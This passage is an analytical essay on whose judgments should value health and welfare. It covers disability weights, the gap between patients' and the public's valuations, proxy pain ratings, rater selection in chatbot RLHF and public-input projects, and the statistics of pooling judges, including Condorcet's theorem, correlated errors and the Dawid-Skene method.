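The highest weights in 2012 were 0.76 for acute schizophrenia and 0.71 for severe multiple sclerosis, and mild anaemia had one of the lowest, at 0.005. The countries agreed surprisingly closely. Each survey's scores had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the scores from all the surveys combined, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.) These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the combined data included each survey's own answers. But the online and Tanzanian scores came from separate groups of people with very different amounts of schooling, and the correlation between them was still 0.89.

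Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, objected that the weights had no clear meaning and that the study overstated international agreement. Chronic back pain has a weight of about 0.37 and blindness about 0.20, but the meaning of these weights is a real difficulty, because a rater asked which person is healthier could be thinking of pain, independence or life expectancy. Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health rather than welfare, partly because they expected people in different societies to agree more about health. They suggest this choice may help explain why the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20. A blind woman may be perfectly healthy and still find life much harder because she can't see, and infertility, which has a weight of about 0.01, can devastate people who are otherwise well. International agreement about who is healthier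 therefore doesn't show that people agree about who is better off.

Nord's other complaint also has some merit, because correlation is a weak test of agreement. If every weight in one country were half the weight in another, the correlation would be perfect. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people whose weights correlated highly with the global ones, but the weights for 55 of 226 conditions differed by more than a factor of two. The household surveys of 2012 couldn't have detected differences of scale like these, because they left out the questions comparing illness with death.

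The weights also depend heavily on the descriptions. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added answers from 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and rewrote some descriptions that had left out important effects. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 once the description mentioned social isolation, and the weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 once the description mentioned incontinence. Otherwise, conditions in both studies kept almost the same weights. The Europeans' answers to the questions about health programmes did not seem valid, so the researchers again used the earlier online answers to set the scale. So tens of thousands of people helped rank the conditions, but a much smaller, mostly highly educated group determined how bad they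 were compared with death.

### Why patients and the public disagree

Many people with serious disabilities say their lives are good, although outsiders expect those lives to be miserable. Researchers call this the disability paradox. The paradox suggests that a survey of the general public will undervalue such lives, but the evidence from health valuation is more complicated.

*Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical health states. When patients valued their own health and the public valued a description, the patients gave higher values. But in studies that used the time trade-off, patients gave significantly lower values than the public. Even the direction of the gap depends on the method and on what people are valuing, so no single figure can describe it. *Using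 Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* mentions one meta-analysis that found no significant difference and a larger, more recent one that found one.

Adaptation is one explanation for the higher values that patients give their own health. Helgesson and colleagues distinguish several kinds. A cyclist who loses the use of his legs may take up wheelchair racing, or become so skilled with his wheelchair that he can do most of what he did before. He may come to care about different things. He may also give up hope of doing much, or avoid admitting how limited he has become. Most people would want a valuation to include his new skills, but many would hesitate to count his lowered hopes as an improvement. A hedonist would count them if they made the cyclist happier, but someone who thinks achievement is good in itself would say he had lost something even if he no longer missed it.

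Another explanation is that healthy people don't imagine illness accurately. When they read that someone can't walk, they think of stairs and forget that he still enjoys music, food and his friends. They also tend to imagine the first weeks after an accident instead of an ordinary day five years later. They may miss differences that matter a lot to patients, such as whether someone who is paralysed on one side can still speak. But the low original weights for hearing loss and spinal injury suggest that the public can also underrate a problem when its description leaves out an important consequence.

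Patients and the public may also use the scale differently. For a woman with severe arthritis, 10 out of 10 might mean a day without pain, while for her healthy neighbour it might mean being able to run a marathon. If both rate their own health 8, they are describing very different conditions. The time trade-off is less prone to this problem because a year means the same to both, but they may still imagine "full health" differently. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, think measurement methods probably explain most of the gap.

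If adaptation explains the gap between patients' values and the public's, the public may be right about the first months of an illness and patients about the later years. If the public fails to imagine life with the illness accurately, its values are mistaken. If the groups only use the scale differently, they may not disagree at all. However, the two groups nearly agree on hypothetical states, which suggests that a general difference in how people use numbers does not fully explain the gap, because it should have affected those answers too. The gap seems to depend partly on whether people are valuing a life they know or a short description of one.

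Some of the difference between patients' and the public's valuations could disappear if everyone valued the same thing. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that whether to ask patients or the public is a separate choice from whether to ask about experienced or imagined states. Patients can value states they have never been in, and members of the public can value their own present health. A large survey that asked everyone about their own health would include many people who were ill, without recruiting them as patients. Severe states are rare, however, so even a large survey might include few people who could value them from experience.

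### Who should supply the values

The main argument for relying on patients' judgments is that patients know what the illness is like. They also have the most at stake and are less likely than outsiders to be prejudiced against people with their condition. Defenders of public values answer that taxpayers fund health care and should have a say in how it is spent. Healthy people also don't know which illnesses they will get, so they have no reason to favour one group of patients over another.

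Helgesson and colleagues conclude that experience is probably the most accurate source, because people who have an illness are better informed about it. They reject the taxpayer argument as irrelevant to accuracy. The argument may show that the public should decide how to spend the money, but not that the public knows how bad the illness is. This seems right. A government could ask patients to value their health and then ask the public how to set priorities. But Helgesson and colleagues add that a health state may include lost opportunities as well as feelings. In that case, an outsider might notice a loss that the patient no longer notices.

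Neither the public's values nor patients' own consistently favour patients, so there is less reason to worry that patients will exaggerate their illness to attract funding. Suppose the public values life with an illness at 0.4 and patients value it at 0.7. A cure that gives someone ten years of full health instead of ten years of illness is worth 6 QALYs by the public's values and only 3 by the patients'. A treatment that adds ten years of life without curing the illness is worth 4 QALYs by the public's values and 7 by the patients'. Patients' higher values therefore make a cure look less worthwhile and a life-extending treatment more worthwhile.

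In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, requires valuations to reflect the general population. Until this year it relied on public preferences collected in the early 1990s, but on 27 August 2026 it said it would adopt a new set of public values based on 1,200 interviews (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). The Netherlands also uses public values, according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a study of patients with back pain. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency instead prefers values from people who have the condition, according to its 2017 guidelines.

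The change in Britain will affect which treatments patients can get. Lamb, writing for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, which has a commercial interest in the result, says that treatments that extend life will generally look more cost-effective under the new values, and treatments that only improve its quality will look less so. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. This could happen even though no one has found their illnesses to be milder, because the new values come from a new sample of the public answering questions about imaginary illnesses.

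### People who cannot say how they feel

A newborn can't complete a time trade-off, and someone with severe dementia may be unable to say whether her hip hurts. Other people have to judge for them, and have sometimes been badly wrong. As late as the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors believed that babies hardly felt pain.

We can test observers on patients who can speak. *Medical Evidence Influence on Inpatients and Nurses Pain Ratings Agreement* treats a patient's own report as the most valid measure of pain available and notes that carers both overestimate and underestimate pain. In hospitals, they often underestimate it. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* found that emergency doctors rated pain lower than the patient did in 70 per cent of 77 cases, and higher in 17 per cent. On average,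 the doctors gave 6.3 out of 10 and the patients 7.0.

Nurses made similar mistakes. In *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department*, 100 patients rated their pain 8.2 on average, while nurses rated it 6.8. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.53, which means that the nurses' ratings accounted for little more than a quarter of the variation in the patients'. Adding 1.4 to each of the nurses' ratings would therefore correct the average but still leave many individual patients with the wrong score.

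Familiarity with a patient may help people judge the patient's pain, but they can still miss it. *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* compared 75 intensive-care patients' ratings of their pain with ratings by their nurses and a researcher. The nurses' ratings were within one point of the patient's 73 per cent of the time, and the researcher's were 58 per cent of the time. But 33 per cent of patients rated their pain at 4 or more, while only 18 per cent of nurses did. The nurses were therefore most likely to miss the pain that patients found hardest to accept.

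All these patients could correct the people judging them, and observers may make different errors with people who can't. *An Eye Tracking Investigation of Pain Decoding* showed observers videos of adults in pain and compared their ratings with a detailed coding of the facial expressions. On average, the observers overestimated the pain of older people with dementia and underestimated that of older people without it. The errors varied widely within the dementia group, with observers overestimating the women's pain and underestimating the men's. Coding facial expressions is also less direct than asking a patient, because a face can show more or less pain than the person feels, and dementia itself may change someone's expressions.

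Doctors and parents cannot check their judgments of an infant's pain against a self-report, so they rely on signs such as crying, facial expression and heart rate. They can give a painkiller and see whether the signs fade, which is better evidence than a single impression. But a drug that made a baby too sleepy to cry would produce much the same change whether or not it relieved the pain.

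## Developers, crowd workers and representative publics as judges in AI training

People paid to rate a chatbot's answers are usually judging them on behalf of strangers. Developers have to decide who these raters should be and what to do when a rater disagrees with them. Coyne argues that developers have given raters three different roles, often without distinguishing them. Raters may provide evidence about which answers are better, they may have the authority to decide as representatives of the public, or they may apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to review.

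Suppose a rater marks a joke about a religion as offensive, but the developer thinks the joke is harmless. If her job is to apply the developer's judgment, she has made a mistake and the developer can correct it. If her rating is meant as evidence, the developer has a reason to reconsider. If she belongs to a group with the authority to decide, the developer should follow the group's verdict even if it still disagrees.

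### Raters who extend the developer's judgment

According to Coyne, a developer that wants raters to extend its own judgment should choose people likely to answer as it would. It can ask them which answer best fits company policy and check their work against its own staff's answers. When raters disagree, it can treat the disagreement as noise and take the majority's answer. The raters' verdicts are then evidence only of what the developer would have said.

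Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked a model's answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked them to list the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for at least 75 per cent agreement and an average grade of 6, but these were soft limits and the final choice was subjective.

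After hiring the raters, the researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. To save money, they usually had only one person judge each comparison, so most of the training data could not show where raters disagreed. When they measured agreement separately, two raters made the same choice 72.6 per cent of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues said their model had learned the raters' preferences, as well as the researchers' own, because the researchers had written the instructions. OpenAI's customers also had some influence because they supplied most of the prompts. OpenAI had chosen these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Of the 19 raters who answered a demographic survey, three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17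 per cent. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

To test whether InstructGPT suited only the people who had trained it, OpenAI hired more raters from the same suppliers, without giving them a screening test. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than the original raters. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on a few individuals' tastes. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people who disagree about many things could easily agree that InstructGPT was better. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence about how people judge contested answers.

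Screening for agreement can also exclude the raters a developer most needs. Suppose that 20 of 100 test passages contain an insult that only members of a minority recognise, and the researchers miss all 20. A candidate who spots every insult and agrees with the researchers on 90 per cent of the other 80 passages matches them on only 72, below the 75 per cent cut-off. A candidate who misses every insult but does as well on the rest matches them on 92. OpenAI wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but its test would favour the less sensitive candidate here. Asking candidates which groups they knew about might help, though it relies on their own opinion of their abilities.

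According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, researchers outside OpenAI also typically screen raters for the necessary skills, often by keeping only those who agree closely with experts.

### Raters as independent evidence

If raters are meant to supply evidence, who should rate depends on what the evidence is about. To check whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine, a developer needs people who know about medicines. It can treat their agreement as a sign that they are right, and a majority verdict may be enough. To find out whether a community considers a joke offensive, it needs a cross-section of that community or people who know it well. Coyne argues that agreement is a poor test of quality in this case, because the community may really be divided. The developer should record what share found the joke offensive, since a split such as 60 to 40 is part of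 the answer.

Anthropic, another AI developer, gave its raters more freedom than OpenAI did. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The workers held written conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers hoped that varied judgments and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully filtered dataset.

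The researchers started with experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk, about 20 of whom had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. They decided whom to keep by reading the workers' conversations, assuming that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also be good judges. They did not select for agreement. When they later compared about 320 of the workers' choices with their own, the two matched only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

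The low figure of 63 per cent isn't necessarily a fault if the workers were supplying independent evidence. Bai and colleagues also had workers review each other's conversations, and found that those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Removing those workers would have removed many of the judgments about hard questions. However, workers also often mistakenly preferred replies containing broken web links. The figure therefore reflects both reasonable disagreement and error, and can't show how much there was of each.

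Twenty people are also a small crowd. Each judged replies in her own conversations, so there was usually no second judgment of the same pair of replies to check hers against.

The workers were not as independent as the researchers' general description suggests. The instructions told them to reward politeness and humility, and not to reward false statements. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with a selected group every day on Slack. Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers' own. Whether it did depends on what the researchers told them. Explaining that the model had no internet access, as the instructions did, improved the workers' evidence by helping them recognise that the model must have invented a flight price. But telling them to value humility replaced their idea of a good reply with Anthropic's.

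These two rater policies date from 2022. Both companies have released many models since, so we can't tell from the policies who rates current models' answers.

### Asking a wider public

Coyne thinks raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. They would then form a "mini-legislature". The developer should tell them what their answers will decide, for instance by asking whether the system should be able to produce a certain output. It should not remove raters for disagreeing with each other or with its staff. Majority rule is the usual way to settle their disagreements, but Coyne says it needs a moral defence, especially where the same minority might keep losing. Some researchers have built systems, such as jury learning, that let a developer choose how much each group's judgments count.

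Collective Constitutional AI was an early attempt to involve the public. In Constitutional AI, a language model compares answers by applying a list of written principles, which replaces many of the human ratings. Anthropic's staff wrote the original list. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. According to *C3AI* (2025), participants voted on proposed guidelines, and the researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped them, rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. The four people who led the project did the rewriting, according to the contributions list in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024).

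*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as the one trained on Anthropic's or better. This suggests that consulting the public need not make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the public chose the right principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, so people who voted against a principle are bound by it too. *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Participants might therefore win a vote without much effect on what the model does.

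OpenAI consulted people in more countries. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked the answers by their own preference, without reading the Spec, and explained their choices. Another AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.

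Participants agreed with that model about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most about honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The result is encouraging for OpenAI, but it measures support for the Spec only indirectly. The model that applied the Spec had already learned from human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledged, which might partly explain the agreement. The Spec also leaves room for interpretation, so a different model could have ranked the answers differently.

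OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. Researchers drafted some proposals after reading the participants' comments, and a language model generated others. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. They considered matters that participants had not been asked about, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

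The participants therefore had some influence on OpenAI's rules but no authority in Coyne's sense. OpenAI treated their rankings as evidence of what people want and kept the decision for itself. OpenAI would have given them some authority by promising in advance to adopt, say, any change that two-thirds of them supported unless it could show the change was dangerous. The reviewers' concern about manipulation was reasonable, and a person who ranks four answers to a single prompt is poorly placed to weigh it. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, and a survey of this kind cannot do that.

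In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a further study based on the same participants. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated what a good answer should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. The full dataset contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user requested it, while others wanted the Islamic context explained. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

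To test the criteria, 982 people, of whom 297 were new to the project, ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. In individual comparisons, people preferred the answer that met the criteria better a little over 60 per cent of the time. The criteria predicted the group's average ranking better, ordering about three-quarters of the pairs correctly, as we would expect if people want different things. Hitzig and colleagues recommend using the scores mainly to diagnose how models behave, and say that a higher score is not always better.

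### Mixing the jobs

Coyne's main criticism is that developers combine jobs that undermine each other. A company that keeps only the raters who agree with its staff can't honestly present their verdicts as the public's. It would be claiming public authority for its own opinions, and might also seem to share responsibility for any harm while making all the decisions itself. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by acknowledging that their own preferences had shaped InstructGPT.

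Coyne also objects that the instructions were vague. The InstructGPT raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts they would have known whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. This is partly unfair, because the instructions define all three words in detail. But in borderline cases, raters had to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. So in the hardest cases, they had to switch from OpenAI's definitions to their own taste.

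Coyne suggests that this kind of confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree, but there are probably other causes. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summarising texts in which the researchers, who presumably knew what standard they had in mind, agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. People who understand a question the same way can still answer differently when two summaries are about equally good.

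Coyne accepts that a mixture can be coherent. For example, a developer may want its raters to extend its own judgment, and that judgment may be that the model should avoid whatever a community finds insulting. In that case, the developer should choose raters who know the community rather than raters who agree with its staff.

Coyne thinks evidence and authority are the easiest jobs to combine, and cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries. We have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because their members are chosen at random.

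A jury can be both accurate and representative largely because the jurors hear witnesses and arguments from both sides at trial before they decide. Each then says what she believes happened, not what her neighbours would say. Raters seldom get anything like a trial. Most people in a random sample of the public won't know whether a dose of medicine is safe. A developer could admit only people who pass a test, but the test may change who is in the sample. Suppose half the population has a degree, and 80 per cent of graduates pass but only 40 per cent of other people do. Two-thirds of those who pass will then be graduates. OpenAI's requirement that participants read English may have had a similar effect on its survey.

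This conflict disappears when the question is about the public's own reactions. If a developer wants to know how many people find a joke offensive, each rater only has to report her own reaction honestly, and a representative sample will give a fairly accurate answer. For questions that require knowledge, a developer could copy the trial by giving a representative group expert evidence and time to discuss it. The group's verdict would no longer reflect what the uninformed public thinks, but that loss may be acceptable.

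It is harder for one rater than for a group to both represent a community and judge what is true. Suppose most people in a rater's town wrongly believe that a vaccine causes infertility, and she has to judge an answer that correctly denies it. She can't represent the town's view without marking down a correct answer. It would be better to choose raters so that the group is representative, and ask each of them only for her own honest judgment.

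Coyne recommends separating the questions and using different raters for each. The developer can decide whether its chatbot sounds cheerful or formal, people with relevant knowledge can check doses, and a community can say what it finds offensive. A representative group can decide whether the chatbot should take a position on political controversies. This is sensible, though it would cost more, and someone still has to decide what happens when the verdicts conflict, as they might on the safety of an abortion pill, which is both a medical and a political question.

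### Which verdicts are about welfare

None of these projects asked raters directly whether an answer would make anyone's life go better.

| Project | What people judged | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Which outputs best served a customer's request | Quality, with truth and harm |
| Anthropic, helpfulness task | Which reply to their own request was more helpful and honest | Quality for the person asking |
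| Anthropic, harmfulness task | Which reply was worse | Harm |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Which rules a chatbot should follow | Permissibility |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Which answer they preferred on a sensitive subject | Permissibility and quality |

Harm is closely related to welfare but not identical to it. The InstructGPT instructions counted damage to property, the environment and important institutions as harm, along with injury to people. OpenAI at first asked raters to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. It asked instead about visible features, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. Raters can't tell from these features whether a story will upset the person who asked for it.

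Judgments of permissibility may depend on welfare, but they also depend on rights, fairness and law. In one CoVal prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion was that the answer should encourage the parent to express unconditional love, which plausibly matters for the child's welfare. Another was that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, which is a moral claim. In the shorter version of the dataset, each counts for one point, so an answer's total score doesn't show which kind of criterion it met.

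Anthropic's helpfulness task came closest to asking people about their own benefit, because workers judged replies to requests they had written themselves. But they were paid to make requests and may not have needed the help. They also had to choose a reply before they could try any of the advice. Anthropic's instructions included the example of someone who wants a new dog and a cat to get along, and a confident reply that wrongly recommends always feeding them together. A worker who did not already know the advice was wrong could not have tested it before choosing.

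## When pooling removes the errors of single judges

Workers who rate a chatbot's advice without trying it may be mistaken. People who pool judgments hope that such mistakes go in different directions and cancel out, as in the argument for common opinion that Sidgwick examined. Whether they cancel depends on how accurate the raters are and how often they make the same mistake. This matters only when verdicts serve as evidence, because voters can't be wrong about something their votes make true.

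### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known argument for large groups in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every judge has the same probability of choosing correctly, and that this probability is greater than one half. It also assumes that the judges are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

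Three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time will all be right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two will be right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. For any odd number of judges, n, the general formula is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n.

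| Number of judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows why the theorem alone can't justify pooling. If most people overrate fame, each of them is more likely than not to be wrong about whether a famous singer enjoys her life more than a music teacher does. A survey of 101 such people will almost certainly give the wrong answer. Mill's judges, to whom Saunders applied the theorem, would do no better on a comparison that each of them would probably get wrong.

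Independence is also hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent, because the same things may have influenced them all. If 101 people have read the same glowing review of a hotel, they may all expect to enjoy it, and if the review is wrong, most of them will be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat that make everyone judge worse.

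One way to repair the theorem is to assume only that judges err independently given the evidence they share. This assumption is more realistic, but it makes the assumption about competence less realistic. People may be right about most questions, but they are probably wrong more often than right when the shared evidence is misleading. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann published a more modest theorem in 2013 that requires only that judges tend to be competent. Roughly, evidence that helps them must be at least as common as evidence that misleads them to the same degree.

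For example, suppose the evidence is helpful for three-quarters of questions about pleasure, and each judge gets 70 per cent of these right. On the other quarter, the evidence is misleading and each judge gets only 30 per cent right. Each judge is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority verdict of 11 judges is right about 71 per cent of the time, and that of 101 judges about 75 per cent, whereas Condorcet's theorem gives 98 per cent for 101 equally accurate judges whose errors are independent. Adding more judges hardly helps after that, because a large group is almost always right when the evidence is helpful and wrong when it is misleading.

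A different problem arises when some judges are more reliable than others. If a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time joins two who are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote will be right only about 79 per cent of the time. A larger group may still be the better choice if nobody knows who the good judge is.

The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of taste may not have one, and that an ambiguous question has no clear standard of correctness. "Is a walk more pleasant than a bath?" may have both problems, since it doesn't specify a person. "Will Ana enjoy this walk more than a bath?" has an answer that Ana can report afterwards and that other people can get right or wrong.

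### Why a thousand raters may be worth only five

Raters often estimate a number rather than vote. Suppose several people estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much Ana would enjoy singing in the local choir. Each estimate contains a random error with variance σ², where the standard deviation σ measures how far the errors typically spread. Any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help us predict another's, and if ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error.

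To find the variance of the average of n estimates, we add the n variances of the individual errors to the contributions of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each of which is ρσ². We then divide by n²:

Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term in the square brackets shrinks as more people join, but the first doesn't. If σ is 20 points, the standard deviation of the average changes as follows:

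| Number of raters | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 9.0 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the variance can never fall below 0.2σ². Five independent raters already reach that variance (σ²/5), so no number of correlated raters can do better than those five. People who grew up in the same town and read the same newspapers could easily have a correlation above 0.2. Someone with a budget for 1,000 raters may therefore do better to find a few groups of people who are likely to make different mistakes.

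Pooling does not reduce a bias that all the raters share. Suppose none of them knows that the choir stands for two hours at a time, which Ana hates, so their estimates of her enjoyment are all biased upward by 15 points. The expected squared error of the average is the square of this bias plus the variance above. For one rater, this is 225 + 400, which corresponds to a typical error of 25 points. For 100 raters whose other errors are independent, it is 225 + 4, which corresponds to a typical error of about 15 points, nearly all of it due to the bias.

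The raters' agreement can make the mistake harder to notice. If Ana would rate the choir 60, the average will be close to 75, and the usual margin of error will be about 4 points. That margin measures how much the average would change with another sample of similar people, who wouldn't know about the standing either.

A conversation could help more than extra estimates here, because one choir member could tell everyone that they will have to stand. But if she wrongly says that Ana will sit down, she will give everyone a new bias.

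### Estimating competence without an answer key

If some raters are much better than others, it makes sense to give them more weight. Suppose Ben is right 90 per cent of the time, Carla and Dev are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Ben says that option A is more pleasant, and the others say B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, Ben's answer gives odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, in favour of A. Carla's and Dev's answers each give odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of B, and multiplying these gives 2.25 to 1. The probability that Ben is right is therefore 9/(9 + 2.25), or 80 per cent, even though he is outvoted.

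In practice, nobody knows these percentages in advance. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating them from the raters' answers alone. They illustrated it with anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients' fitness for an anaesthetic, with no independent record of which assessments were right.

The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, based on the share of raters who gave each answer. The analyst then compares each rater's answers with the provisional ones to estimate how often she makes each kind of mistake. A doctor who rarely judges an unfit patient fit but often judges a fit patient unfit gets a low error rate for unfit patients and a high one for fit patients. The analyst then recalculates the probable answer to each question, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates, and repeats the two steps with the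 new answers until the numbers stop changing.

This can work because accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, provided they make their mistakes independently. In the simplest case, there are two possible answers and each rater is equally accurate whichever is correct. If two raters are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and they agree with probability a, then:

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

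Ben would agree with Carla 58 per cent of the time and with Dev equally often, while Carla and Dev would agree with each other 52 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows only these three figures can narrow Ben's accuracy to two possible values. For Ben, (2p − 1)² is 0.16 × 0.16/0.04, or 0.64, so 2p − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. He is therefore right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time.

The analyst can't tell from the votes whether the raters are usually right or usually wrong, because three raters who were right 10, 40 and 40 per cent of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as Ben, Carla and Dev do. Analysts normally settle this by assuming that most raters are right more often than not, an assumption the jury theorem also needs. So the method can identify the better raters in a group that is competent overall, but it can't show that the group is competent.

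It can also misclassify a correct minority as incompetent. Suppose five raters judge which experience is more pleasant in 100 pairs. All five judge 80 of the pairs correctly. The other 20 pairs involve getting around in a wheelchair, and three raters who have never used one get all 20 wrong. The other two raters have used wheelchairs for years and get them right.

The provisional answers follow the majority, so they are wrong for those 20 pairs. Measured against these answers, the three mistaken raters appear to be right 100 per cent of the time and the two wheelchair users 80 per cent, which is the reverse of the truth. The next round gives more weight to the three, so the wrong answers become more secure. Because the method assumes that raters err independently, it treats three people making the same 20 mistakes as less likely than two people making them. An analyst who then removed the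 "least accurate" raters would remove the only two who had judged those pairs correctly.

To avoid this, the analyst needs information besides the votes. She could include questions with known answers, such as how much several wheelchair users said they were enjoying a journey while they were on it, and see which raters came closest. She should also score raters separately on each subject, since someone who knows about wheelchairs may know nothing about choirs.

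### Learning from someone who has already tried it

Psychologists can check predictions of enjoyment against how people later report feeling. People usually predict their own enjoyment by imagining the event, and this often goes wrong. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) cites studies in which people overestimated how strongly a football result, an election defeat or a failed driving test would affect them. People probably overlook the rest of their lives and their ability to adapt, as healthy people do when they imagine an illness.

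Gilbert and colleagues, in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), tested whether a stranger's report would be a better guide. Undergraduate women each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, some saw the man's photograph and a profile that, according to TIME, included his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and song. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment, then saw the information she had missed, so all the women had the same information before their dates.

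The women who had relied on the stranger's rating made more accurate predictions. Using the rating halved the error, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Yet Walsh and Ayton report that 75 per cent of the participants thought the profile would be the better guide. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would react to an evaluation by a peer, and knowing another student's reaction again helped them more than information about the evaluation.

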